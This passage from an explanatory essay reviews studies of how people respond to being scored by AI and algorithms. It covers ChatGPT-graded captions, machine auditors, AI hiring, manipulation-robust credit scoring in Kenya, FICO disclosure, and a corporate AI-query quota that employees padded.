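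Pasting explains the difference in speed. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as those with it, and once Almog and colleagues adjusted for this, the two groups took about the same time. Pasting doesn't explain the difference in length, because even the captions without pasted text were longer when ChatGPT was the grader.

The increase in pasting may depend on a few people. Across both groups, 26 participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds. The groups differ by about 200 pasted captions out of 4,160, and about ten people could produce that difference by pasting in every round.

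It is also debatable whether pasting was gaming. Almog and colleagues did not block it, and they told participants afterwards that they had no problem with tools like ChatGPT. The human graders gave pasted captions higher marks. An employer who just wants good captions might accept pasted ones, but one paying for people's own descriptions, perhaps to check an AI's work, would not.

#### Did the captions get worse?

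Almog and colleagues report that captions written for ChatGPT scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower in quality than captions of the same length written for a human. This was true whether ChatGPT or people did the grading.

Without that adjustment, the graders disagree. ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded every caption, whoever it was meant for, with these average marks out of nine:

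| Who graded the captions | Captions written for ChatGPT | Captions written for a human |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Graduate students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

ChatGPT rated the captions written for it as worse, while the graduate students rated them as slightly better. The students' preference came from the captions that contained pasted text. When Almog and colleagues separated captions with and without pasted text, the students' ratings no longer differed significantly between the groups.

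The adjustment matters because an employer receives the whole caption. If a longer caption is better because it describes more of the picture, holding length fixed leaves out a real benefit of AI assessment. If the extra words are padding, the adjusted figure is more useful.

Comparing captions of equal length can also mislead. A 250-character caption was average for people writing for ChatGPT but longer than average for people writing for a human, so the comparison may set typical writers in the first group against unusually thorough writers in the second. That could make the ChatGPT group look worse even if AI assessment harmed nobody's work. The safest conclusion is that people wrote more for ChatGPT and that the extra length improved quality less than it should have, but whether their work was worse overall depends on who grades it.

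Any loss of quality need not be strategic, because some participants may have cared less about impressing ChatGPT. Asked how much a high score would please them, leaving aside the money, participants with a human grader answered 4.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.09 for those graded by ChatGPT.

### When people guess wrong

In Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification, people see the scoring rule before they decide how to respond. Nobody in the experiments on self-description or captions saw how the assessor would score their answers, but they still changed their behaviour based on what they believed an AI rewards. Keeping a rule secret therefore doesn't stop people from trying to game it.

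Knowing that an AI is the judge may keep people from scoring well. Captions written for ChatGPT earned lower marks from ChatGPT than captions written for someone else. Almog and colleagues suspect that participants expected human graders to prefer concise writing. However, an extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from human graders and only half a point from ChatGPT. At that rate, the 22 extra characters people wrote for ChatGPT would have gained them about 0.1 points, but their average mark was 0.27 points lower. The suggestion about conciseness is a hypothesis, whereas Goergen and colleagues measured beliefs directly and then changed them.

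Attempts to game a score can do damage even when they fail to raise it. Suppose a company wants an event planner with good intuition, and its AI can recognise one. An intuitive applicant who assumes that the AI favours analysts hides the quality the company is looking for. The applicant loses the job and the company loses a good planner, even though the scoring rule was sound. A more accurate rule would not help, because the information is already false when the AI applies the rule.

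These beliefs may not last. Almog and colleagues ran their experiment in November 2024 with GPT-4o, then the most advanced version of ChatGPT. Newer models have long since overtaken it and might reward length differently. People who have since grown used to talking to chatbots about their feelings might also be less likely to assume that an AI judges only on logic.

### Honesty and effort

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) tested whether people lie more when a machine checks their claims. In the experiment, 170 students at a German university each drew a numbered card and privately reported the number, from 1 to 6. One student in each session won €15 times the number they had reported. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards were 2s, which let the researchers identify the liars.

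Either the experimenter or a computer program following fixed rules then decided whether to check the winner's card and whether to cut the prize for a false report. The chances of a check and a cut were the same in both cases. A winner who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% chance of losing most of the prize but would still receive €60 on average, twice as much as for an honest report.

When students knew the checking rules, about as many lied when a human applied them (48%) as when a machine did (49%). When they didn't know the rules, 47% told the machine the biggest lie they could, compared with 21% for the human. The share who lied at all was also higher for the machine (58% against 40%), but with only about 40 students in each group, that difference could be chance.

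Students generally thought that humans made more errors than machines, so they probably did not lie to the machine because they expected it to miss the lie. They may have minded being caught by a machine less than being caught by a person, but that alone would not explain why the difference appeared only when the rules were hidden. The program was much simpler than a modern AI, and it verified a fact rather than judging anyone's work. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite other research in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of the situation than they did alone. A machine can therefore make people more honest than they would be unobserved, though a human observer might have a larger effect.

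Experiments on effort have had mixed results. Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked people to generate ideas while either an algorithm or a human monitored them, in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. In two experiments, with 157 and 117 participants, people performed worse under the algorithm. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that found no significant difference in online workers' performance or motivation under AI and human managers. Other studies have found higher productivity under AI management, particularly among workers who value consistency and impartiality.

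In many of these experiments, researchers only pretend that an AI is in charge. But for *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built working AI managers inside the video game Minecraft. They hired 382 players to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

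Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that applied rules about players' progress paid 18 cents, but the researchers detected no drop in players' reported motivation or in how fair they thought their ratings were. A second AI, trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents, and both measures fell. A low score from an AI therefore doesn't always discourage people, but there are limits to what they will accept. The muted reaction to the first AI concerns Dong and colleagues, because workers who don't resent a low rating may not challenge an unfair one.

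### When a job is at stake

Most of these experiments involved small sums and lasted an hour or so. People might try harder to please an AI that decides whether they get a job, or learn over several applications what works.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) invited 2,535 real applicants for programming, web design and content-writing jobs to record answers to interview questions. They told about half that an AI would judge the recordings, while the rest expected the hiring team to judge them. The completion rate was three percentage points lower for the AI-judged group, a difference small enough to be chance. Having to record the interview made a much bigger difference, as 40% of those invited to record one completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. Applicants who aren't put off by an AI judge may still try to impress it,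 so this result does not contradict the findings on self-description.

A commercial AI and professional recruiters then both scored the completed recordings, regardless of which assessor the applicants had expected. Applicants whom the AI scored one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role a year later, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. The AI's scores therefore still contained some useful information, whatever applicants did to impress their assessors, but those scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role.

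Some people avoid being judged by an AI instead of trying to game it. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), participants wrote a job application and decided whether to submit it to different kinds of assessor, with more money for those who succeeded. Application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower for women and 3.2 points lower for men when ChatGPT was the only judge than when a human was. Women who disliked competition applied least often, although ChatGPT gave their applications the highest marks of any group. They were too pessimistic about their chances and lost out as a result. In an earlier field experiment cited in the paper, however, the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the proportion of women among the top applicants for technology jobs.

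Professional tennis provides evidence from people with more experience of automated assessment. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examines umpires after 2006, when tournaments began to let players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. Almog and colleagues report that the system changed both how many mistakes umpires made and what kind. However, nobody had assessed their calls in this way before, so the umpires may have been responding to being reviewed at all rather than to being reviewed by a machine.

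## Field experiments with credit scores

A lender that wants to account for gaming needs to know how hard it is for borrowers to change each habit its score uses. Three economists measured this in Kenya by paying people to change how they used their phones. They then tested whether a scoring rule built on those measurements stayed accurate once people knew how it worked. In a trial in the United States, a lender encouraged borrowers to look at their credit scores, and researchers tracked whether the borrowers paid their bills on time.

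The Kenyan experiment imitated digital credit, small loans that people apply for and receive by phone. The lender's app runs in the background and records calls, texts, movements and other activity. A statistical model uses these records to predict who will repay. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. A typical loan was about $5.

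Borrowers learn which habits raise their limit. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the hope of larger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account. This could make them more creditworthy, since savings can help a person repay. By contrast, a fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out what one lender's model rewarded, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. An earlier version of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) adds that several lenders cut back their lending after people manipulated their scores.

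### Paying people to change their habits

Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making real loans, so they built an app that worked like a lender's but paid rewards instead. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, from the number of texts a person sent to how full they kept the battery. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. In their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, they had expected about 1,200, but a larger budget let them recruit more.

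Each Wednesday the app offered every participant a challenge that ran until the following Tuesday. There were three kinds:

- In control weeks, participants earned a flat payment however they used their phones. These weeks showed the researchers how people behaved when they had nothing to gain by changing.
- Simple challenges paid for a single habit, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers chose the habit and the rate at random. A few challenges deducted money for each action instead.
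- Complex challenges paid up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that the participant was a certain kind of person, such as a high earner.

The first two kinds of challenge supplied the data for building scoring rules, and the complex challenges tested those rules between November 2019 and January 2020. In these, the researchers decided whom to reward, a simple formula computed the score, and a week's payment depended on that score. Making more phone calls does not raise anyone's income, so whatever people did to look like high earners was gaming.

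### From payments to manipulation costs

The model behind the experiment has the same form as the one for the customer who walks or shakes a phone to earn a reward. Suppose a person normally sends x₀ texts a week, and the app starts to pay β cents for each text. Sending x texts instead of x₀ costs the person c(x − x₀)²/2 in money, time and trouble. The next text therefore costs about c(x − x₀), and the person keeps going until that equals the payment. The result is

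x = x₀ + β/c

The habit shifts by the payment divided by the manipulation cost, c. The researchers chose the payments and observed the shifts, so they could work out c for each habit. The table gives some of the estimates and the predicted shift for a payment of half a cent per action.

| Habit | Manipulation cost (cents per action squared) | Predicted change for half a cent per action |
|---|---|---|
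| Texts sent | 0.035 | 14 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 14 more |
| Texts sent or received from 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 9 more |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 1 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.5 more |
| Number of people who text you | 6.04 | 0.1 more |

The unit looks odd because each extra action costs more than the one before. At 0.035, the tenth extra text costs about a third of a cent in effort and the twentieth about 0.7 cents, so someone who earns half a cent per extra text stops at around 14. The second extra call costs nearly a cent.

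Most of the pattern is unsurprising. Sending more texts is easy, making more calls is harder, and getting other people to call is harder still. The number of texts received is almost as easy to change as the number sent, perhaps because people often reply to texts. Comparisons between habits measured in different units are less meaningful. The estimated cost of making one's average evening call a second longer is 19,761, but a second of average call length isn't comparable with a text.

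Some of the individual estimates are uncertain. In the simple challenges, each extra cent per text led people to send an estimated 25 more texts, close to the 29 that the model implies. The 2023 version reported a small margin of error for that estimate. The newer version accounts for the same people appearing in many weeks, and its margin is five times as wide, so this response by itself could be due to chance. The evidence that people responded to payments in general is much stronger.

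Björkegren and colleagues also checked the assumption that doubling a payment doubles the change in behavior. It held approximately for rewards, but people seemed to respond less to deductions, which few participants faced. Paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them. Most such side effects were too small or uncertain to measure, so the researchers set them all to zero in their model, which treats each habit separately.

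People also differed in how easily they could change their habits. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others. The survey answers explained only part of the variation. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their habits as someone at the 10th.

### How the robust rule uses its inputs

As in Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming reduces accuracy because of these differences between people. If everyone gamed by the same amount, the formula could subtract that amount.

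The researchers first decided what they would ideally pay each person, which they called y. For income, y was $10 for anyone in the top tenth of earners and proportionally less for people who earned less. They then trained two kinds of rule to predict y from phone use, each with at most three inputs. With one input, a standard rule picks the fixed amount α and the weight β that make the average of

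(y − α − βx₀)²

as small as possible. It assumes that people will go on behaving as they did in the control weeks. A strategy-robust rule makes the average of

(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²

as small as possible, where c varies from person to person. The rule can't observe each person's c, so the training procedure averages over the range of costs that the experiment suggested. Björkegren and colleagues used LASSO, a common method that keeps weights small and drops weak inputs, as their standard rule, and limited the robust rule's weights in the same way.

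The weight appears twice in the second formula because it affects both how much people change a habit and how much that change adds to their score. Gaming therefore adds β × β/c, or β²/c, to a person's score. Halving the weight removes three-quarters of the points gained by gaming.

The two rules for guessing who was a high earner had these weights, in cents per action:

| Input | Standard rule | Robust rule |
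|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | not used |
| Texts sent or received from 6pm to 10pm | not used | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so both rules rewarded calls and penalised texts. The robust rule cut the weight on texts sent by nearly three-quarters but kept most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change. By the model's estimates, a typical person who knew the standard rule would send 11 fewer texts and gain about 4.5 cents. Under the robust rule, the same person would send 3 fewer and gain 0.3 cents.

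Those sums are trivial next to an average payment of more than $3. Most of the correction comes from anticipating that a few people will change their habits far more than the typical person. When Björkegren and colleagues removed this variation from their model, it predicted the accuracy of disclosed rules no better than a model that ignored gaming.

A robust rule doesn't always put less weight on habits that are easy to change. In one simulation, the people the rule was meant to select were the better gamers. Their gaming helped to identify them, and the robust rule was more accurate than it would have been if nobody had gamed. A lender would need evidence that good borrowers are better at gaming before relying on this effect.

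### Accuracy with hidden and disclosed rules

Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned people in the complex challenges to a standard or a robust rule, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. With a hidden rule, participants knew only what the app was meant to predict and how much they could earn. With a disclosed rule, they also saw the formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and could move sliders to see how much they would earn with different habits.

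People who couldn't see the rule often guessed wrong about what it rewarded, as many people seem to do with AI assessors. The standard rule for looking like a high earner rewarded more calls and fewer texts, but people who tried to do this without seeing the rule made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts than usual. Both changes were small enough to be chance. Across all the complex challenges, 39% of the estimated changes in habits went in the rewarded direction when the rule was hidden, compared with 75% when the researchers disclosed it.

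The next table shows how far each rule's payments were from the ideal payments, in dollars. The figures are root mean squared errors, a type of average that counts large mistakes more heavily. The challenges covered income and seven other characteristics, including intelligence test scores, marital status and technical skill.

| | Income: standard | Income: robust | All eight: standard | All eight: robust |
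|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reason to game | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Model's forecast for disclosed rules | 3.70 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Hidden rules in use | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Disclosed rules in use | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust rules were slightly less accurate on behaviour from the control weeks because they were designed to anticipate gaming. Once participants could see the formulas, the robust rules' error was 11% lower than the standard rules' across all eight characteristics. If the rules were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. For income alone the gap was 5%, but the comparison used only 90 weekly results under one rule and 74 under the other, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

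Disclosure raised the standard rules' error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Replacing a hidden standard rule with a disclosed robust one raised error by 9.3%, to $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that robust rules remove 59% of the error that disclosure adds, but the standard error is 19 percentage points, so the true share could be much smaller or larger. Disclosure raised the robust rules' own error by 11% compared with keeping them hidden.

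These figures have changed since 2023, when Björkegren and colleagues reported that disclosure reduced the standard rules' performance by 17% and the robust rules' by 6%. The 6% seems to compare disclosed robust rules with hidden ones, so the equivalent figure now is 11% rather than 9.3%. The 2023 version left some weeks out of its main analysis because of server failures and a coding mistake. The newer version includes every week with usable data, which may explain at least part of the change. The errors in the table also appear in Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's (2026) online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, so the newer percentages still stand. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight called the 2020 version *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, but "robust" is the better word for rules that still lose accuracy when people see them.

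#### How solid the gain is

The average gain may be larger than a typical user of the method could expect. The researchers preferred characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge in the appendix that this selection may not be representative. Several of the characteristics also described phone use, such as how many texts a person had sent in their first week. Phone records should predict these well until people have a reason to change their texting. The 2023 version reported an advantage of only 4% for disclosed robust rules on income and intelligence together.

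The appendix also lists errors in the implementation. For example, the cost estimates used during the experiment were not the best fit to the data, and the formula for differences in gaming skill was slightly wrong in most weeks. As a result, the robust rules that participants faced differed slightly from the intended ones. Under the researchers' corrected model, the median rule still delivered 90% of the improvement that the best rule would have. A server failure lasting several days also wiped out all the results from one week.

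Some participants took part in both stages. They had already earned money by changing the habits that the later rules scored, so they might not have responded like newcomers. When Björkegren and colleagues excluded these cases, the disclosed robust rules still had the lower error, at $4.11 compared with $4.68.

The model ranked rules much better than it forecast their errors. It predicted that disclosed standard rules would miss by $7.78, but they missed by $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are especially open to gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates to do so. If they are right, a lender could benefit from the method even with fairly rough measurements.

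### Simpler ways to allow for gaming

Measuring manipulation costs took 19 weeks and a custom-built app, so it matters whether an easier method would work. Björkegren and colleagues compared several methods, but only by simulating people's responses with their own model.

A lender could drop the habits that are easiest to change. For income, a standard rule restricted to the half of the habits that are hardest to change had a predicted error of $3.60 after disclosure, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for the unrestricted standard rule. Dropping the easy habits therefore achieved nearly all of the robust rule's gain. It did not help with intelligence. When the researchers allowed only the hardest quarter of habits, none predicted intelligence well enough to use, so the rule offered everyone the same $5.08. A lender would also still need to know which habits are easy to change,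 which the researchers learned from the experiment.

A survey might substitute for an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers how much Kenyans would change various habits for money. One respondent pointed out that if calls cost 4 cents a minute and earned 2 cents a second, two friends could leave a line open all day. The survey's cost estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental ones. Even so, a robust rule for income based on the survey had a predicted error of $3.64, about four-fifths of the way from the standard rule's error to that of the rule based on the experiment. The survey didn't improve the rule for intelligence.

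Companies usually retrain a model on new data after people have responded to it. In the simulations, retraining performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining. This happens because each new rule fits the behaviour that the previous rule produced, and people then respond to the new one. Training on all the past data instead of just the latest round can reduce these swings. In one artificial example, it brought the error to within 5% of the robust rule's, but only after several rounds of serious mistakes.

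### What a real lender would face

No one in the Kenyan experiment borrowed money, so the results can't show whether robust rules would reduce defaults. Predicting repayment differs from guessing income because some habits a lender scores may affect whether a person repays. A borrower who saves more to raise a loan limit may become more likely to repay. A robust rule that gave savings less weight because people change them in response to incentives would discourage this useful change. The method is designed to predict well after people respond, not to encourage improvement.

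The payments were small, although the average payout was similar in size to a typical digital loan at the time. The comparison is loose, since participants kept their rewards and borrowers have to repay their loans. A borrower who wants a much larger loan might pay for help or automate the work. A service that sent texts automatically would make texting far easier to manipulate, and a lender would then have to measure again how hard manipulation is. The complex challenges also lasted only a week each, which gave people little time to discover or share tricks.

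Even without gaming, phone use predicted the characteristics poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence scores. This may be because the participants were fairly similar and the researchers observed them only briefly. For intelligence, the standard rule's error without gaming was $4.97, barely better than the $5.00 error from paying everyone the same amount. A lender whose data predict repayment much better could lose more accuracy to gaming, so the percentages from Kenya may not apply to it.

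The formulas were also much simpler than most modern scoring systems. Three inputs fit on a phone screen, and the effect of each is easy to understand. A borrower facing a model with hundreds of interacting inputs can't work out the best response. Björkegren and colleagues argue that people tend to simplify complicated rules into ones like "make more calls", so preparing for simple responses might be enough. The 2023 version also describes how to build a robust decision tree, which sorts people through yes-or-no questions, but tests it only on made-up examples. Neither version tests a robust neural network or a language model on real people.

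### Showing borrowers their own score

In Kenya, people could raise their scores only by gaming. People can also raise a FICO score, which many American lenders use to judge creditworthiness, by doing what lenders want. The Fair Isaac Corporation calculates the score with a proprietary formula from records of a person's debts and payments. Payment history counts for 35% of the score, so one way to raise it is to pay on time.

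In June 2015 Sallie Mae, an American student-loan company, began showing customers their FICO scores for free on its website. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, used the launch to run a randomised trial with over 400,000 borrowers. About 90% received an email every three months with a link to their latest score, and the rest received none. Everyone could look up their score, but the emails made people more likely to do so. The page showed the score on a scale, with two reasons for it, such as a short credit history or a late payment.

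Nobody set these borrowers a target or paid them to reach one, but they had a reason to care about their score because a higher one can bring cheaper credit. A longer manuscript of the paper (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports that the emails raised the share of borrowers who viewed their score in the first year by 8 percentage points, to 21%.

After a year, 17.5% of the borrowers who got no emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. The rate was 0.7 percentage points lower among borrowers who got emails, a reduction of about 4%. Their average score was 0.7 points higher, on an average of 676. That tiny gain is slightly less than borrowers in the sample typically got from an extra year of credit history.

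The effect on people who looked at their scores may have been much larger. If the emails worked only by getting people to view their scores, the 8% who looked because of the emails must account for the whole difference. On that assumption, viewing the score cut their chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points, roughly half the rate among borrowers who got no emails. The assumption is hard to check because no group received an email that didn't mention the score, and any message from a lender may remind people that they owe money.

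People with low scores, but not the lowest, benefited most. Late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points among borrowers whose scores started between 600 and 638, compared with an average of 0.4 points among everyone else. Many people in the lowest tenth were already more than 90 days behind on a debt, and an email may not have helped them much.

#### Did borrowers improve or just raise their scores?

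Paying bills on time is part of what a credit score is meant to predict, so the fall in late payments counts as improvement. It directly helps lenders and spares borrowers late fees. Shifting balances or opening accounts could raise a score without making anyone more reliable, but Homonoff and colleagues found little sign of this. Borrowers who got the emails used about the same share of their available credit as the others. They were slightly more likely to have a credit card or similar account, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

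The emails don't seem to have taught people how to raise a score. In a survey that 3,511 borrowers completed, over 90% of those who got no emails could identify most good and bad credit habits, and those who got emails did no better. But the borrowers who got emails were more likely to know their own score (59% against 52%) and less likely to overestimate it. Learning that their score was lower than they thought may have prompted some of them to act. Less than 1% of the borrowers answered the survey, and they tended to have higher scores than the rest.

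One such action could be setting up automatic payments, which would keep working after the person had forgotten about the score. This would fit the results from a separate group of 37,393 borrowers whose emails stopped after nine months. A year later, their late payments and scores did not differ significantly from those of people who still got emails. But the effect on late payments faded for everyone, peaking after 12 to 15 months and losing statistical significance after two years, while the small gain in scores lasted.

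Homonoff and colleagues could see only what lenders report to credit bureaus, so they can't rule out that people paid the bills that affect their score at the expense of savings or other parts of their finances. A borrower might, for instance, make a card payment on time by falling behind with a relative who had lent them money. The score would rise and the card company would benefit, but the borrower might be no healthier financially. Credit records alone can't show how often people neglected what the score leaves out in this way.

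The trial also has limitations. The AEA RCT Registry's entry for *Randomizing Provision of Information about FICO Score Availability to Student Loan Borrowers* (2018) became public more than nine months after the trial ended, so readers can't use it to check that the researchers chose their outcomes in advance. The analysis covers only people who kept their Sallie Mae loan for the full two years. If seeing a good score led some borrowers to refinance elsewhere, they would have dropped out of the group that got the emails, and the comparison would be slightly biased. The borrowers' average age was also only 25, and bad habits may be easier to change early in a person's credit history.

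## Records from workplaces, lenders and exams

Employers, lenders and schools keep records that researchers can search for signs of gaming. The people in these records had jobs, loans or diplomas at stake, which is rarely true in an experiment. But nobody randomly assigned the targets, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

### How bunching reveals a response to a target

Suppose the insurer pays its reward at 10,000 steps, and 510 customers finish one day with 8,500 to 11,499 steps. The invented figures below compare the app's records with what customers would have done without the reward. Each block stands for about ten customers.

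| Steps | Expected without a reward | Recorded | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500–8,999 | 110 | 108 | ███████████ |
| 9,000–9,499 | 100 | 80 | ████████ |
| 9,500–9,999 | 90 | 30 | ███ |
| 10,000–10,499 | 80 | 162 | ████████████████ |
| 10,500–10,999 | 70 | 70 | ███████ |
| 11,000–11,499 | 60 | 60 | ██████ |

There are 82 more customers than expected just past 10,000 and 82 fewer below it, so about half of the 162 customers in the tallest bar would have fallen short without the reward. Researchers can't observe the "expected" column directly, so they usually estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the bars well away from the cut-off, or by using records from a time or place with no target.

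All 82 customers may have walked the extra steps, and a spike can also have other causes. Customers who would have walked 12,000 steps may stop at 10,000, which leaves a gap above the target instead of below it. If people report their own figures, many will round them. Whoever keeps the score may adjust it as a favour. And if an institution accepts more people above a cut-off, its records will contain more of them even if nobody's score has changed.

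Gaming can also happen without bunching. An insurer that pays for every extra thousand steps gives customers no reason to stop at any particular number, so a chart of their step counts could look smooth even if most of the steps were fake. Researchers need other evidence to identify gaming, such as what people did to reach the target or what happened when it changed.

### A quota for using AI

A large medical-device company in China provided both kinds of evidence. In March 2025 it gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search company documents and customer records. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of them had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered about 5,000 employees to each send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short got a warning the first time and risked a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they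 fell short again. Managers set this target and software counted the queries, so the assistant itself did not evaluate the employees.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) obtained the text and time of every query for *When Less Is More*. The compulsory scheme did get people to try the assistant, with 46% having used it by the end of April and 59% by the end of June. But after three months, about two-fifths had still not sent a query.

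Few of those who did use it went far past the target. Among employees who sent any queries in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 and only 5% sent more than 220. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier case note on the company, reports that warnings began only below 180 queries. So people bunched at the announced target of 200, even though 180 would have been enough to avoid a warning.

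Many employees waited until the end of the month. They sent about 3% of the month's queries on each workday in the first half, and 7% or 8% a day in the last few days. Work that needs an AI assistant is unlikely to increase so sharply just before a deadline.

The queries themselves are the best evidence. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if the same employee had already sent an identical one that month. They used a language model to classify each query as related or unrelated to the employee's work, and its labels agreed well with human readers' labels on a sample of 1,000. By these measures, 31% of queries under the 200-query target were repeated, personal or off-task.

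The 31% figure is only a rough guide to how much gaming there was. Some people repeat a question because they want a better answer. But an employee who reworded the same question ten times, or asked about a product they already knew well, would have produced queries that looked like real work, so the true share could easily be higher.

#### What happened when the company halved the quota

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches treated it as binding while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, 8 later in the year, and 15 still enforced the old target in December.

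This muddle let Gong and colleagues compare branches that had switched targets with branches that had not. Suppose that average use in one branch falls from 95 queries to 70 after it switches, while use in a branch that still has the old target rises from 95 to 100 over the same period. Without the switch, use in the first branch would probably have risen by 5 too, so the estimated effect of switching is a fall of 30 queries, not 25. Gong and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across all the branches and months, tracking each employee over time.

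They estimate that the lower target cut use by 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26 of those, about 90% of the decline. Other work-related queries fell by about 3, a change small enough to be chance. The spike moved from 200 queries to 100, and more people went well beyond the target, with 25% of active users sending more than 110 queries.

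The average combines two groups whose results differed. The next table shows the estimated change in monthly queries for employees who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target, and for everyone else.

| Employees | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Other work-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had been near 200 | −59 | −39 | −20 |
| Everyone else | +1 | −13 | +14 |

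Among people who had been filling the quota, a third of the queries that disappeared when the target was lowered looked like real work. Either the company lost some useful queries, or these people had been padding their totals with plausible questions that the classifier mistook for real work. The second seems likely for at least some of these people, since they had been trying to reach a number.

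The increase among everyone else is harder to explain. People who had thought 200 was out of reach may have decided 100 was worth a try. People far below a cut-off also give up in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model. First-time use also rose briefly when branches switched, which fits this explanation.

Even employees who had tried the assistant before it became compulsory gamed the target. They sent about 53 fewer queries a month under the lower target, and 38 of the queries they stopped sending had been repeated or off-task.

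#### Did the lower quota raise sales?

Among more than 500 sales employees, the lower target raised monthly sales by an estimated 7%. If that is right, the old target raised usage figures but reduced sales.

However, the estimate comes from only eight branches, and the plausible range runs from 1% to 14%. Leaving out any one branch made little difference, so a single unusual branch can't explain the result, but it could still reflect something else the switching branches had in common. Each branch's personnel team decided when to switch, and a team that acts quickly on a memo from headquarters may work for managers who are better at other things too. Gong and colleagues found no sign that sales or AI use were already changing differently in branches about to switch, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

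The gain is also surprisingly large. In the same data, each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025% lower sales. Sales employees sent 28 fewer of these queries after the change, which would predict a gain of only 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate. Perhaps the old quota distracted people in ways that a count of bad queries doesn't capture, especially at the end of the month, when they may also have been trying to close sales. If not, the true gain is probably closer to the bottom of the range.

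The January case note reported that employees who sent more queries in total sold less. In the September paper, that relationship is tiny and could be due to chance. Whether queries were good or bad is more closely related to sales than the total number sent, but this is also only a correlation, since a salesperson having a bad month might have more time to send bad queries.

The evidence on queries is stronger than the evidence on sales because it covers all 42 branches, and Gong and colleagues found the fall in repeated or off-task queries in every check they ran. The 90% share is less certain because it fell to about 73%, with a larger loss of work-related queries, when they allowed each branch its own trend. They also can't say whether the company would have done better with no quota, because the original order reached every branch at once.

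### Leaderboards of AI use

Some technology companies rank employees by their use of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process. Using tokens just to raise the count has become common enough to have a name, "tokenmaxxing".

A group of Amazon employees built Kirorank, a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by their activity on the company's AI tool for programmers. Some staff responded by setting AI agents to work on pointless tasks, and Amazon had to pay for the computing. The company closed the leaderboard in May 2026. It told reporters that Kirorank was "not a formal or approved tool", according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. But Amazon had an official target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

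No prize seems to have depended on the ranking. Amazon had told employees that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. One employee who admitted to cheating told 404 Media that they did it in response to managers' complaints about low AI use. An engineer at "the Windows maker", quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, also inflated their token use to avoid looking like a low user. These people were protecting themselves, so removing prizes for top users might not have stopped them.

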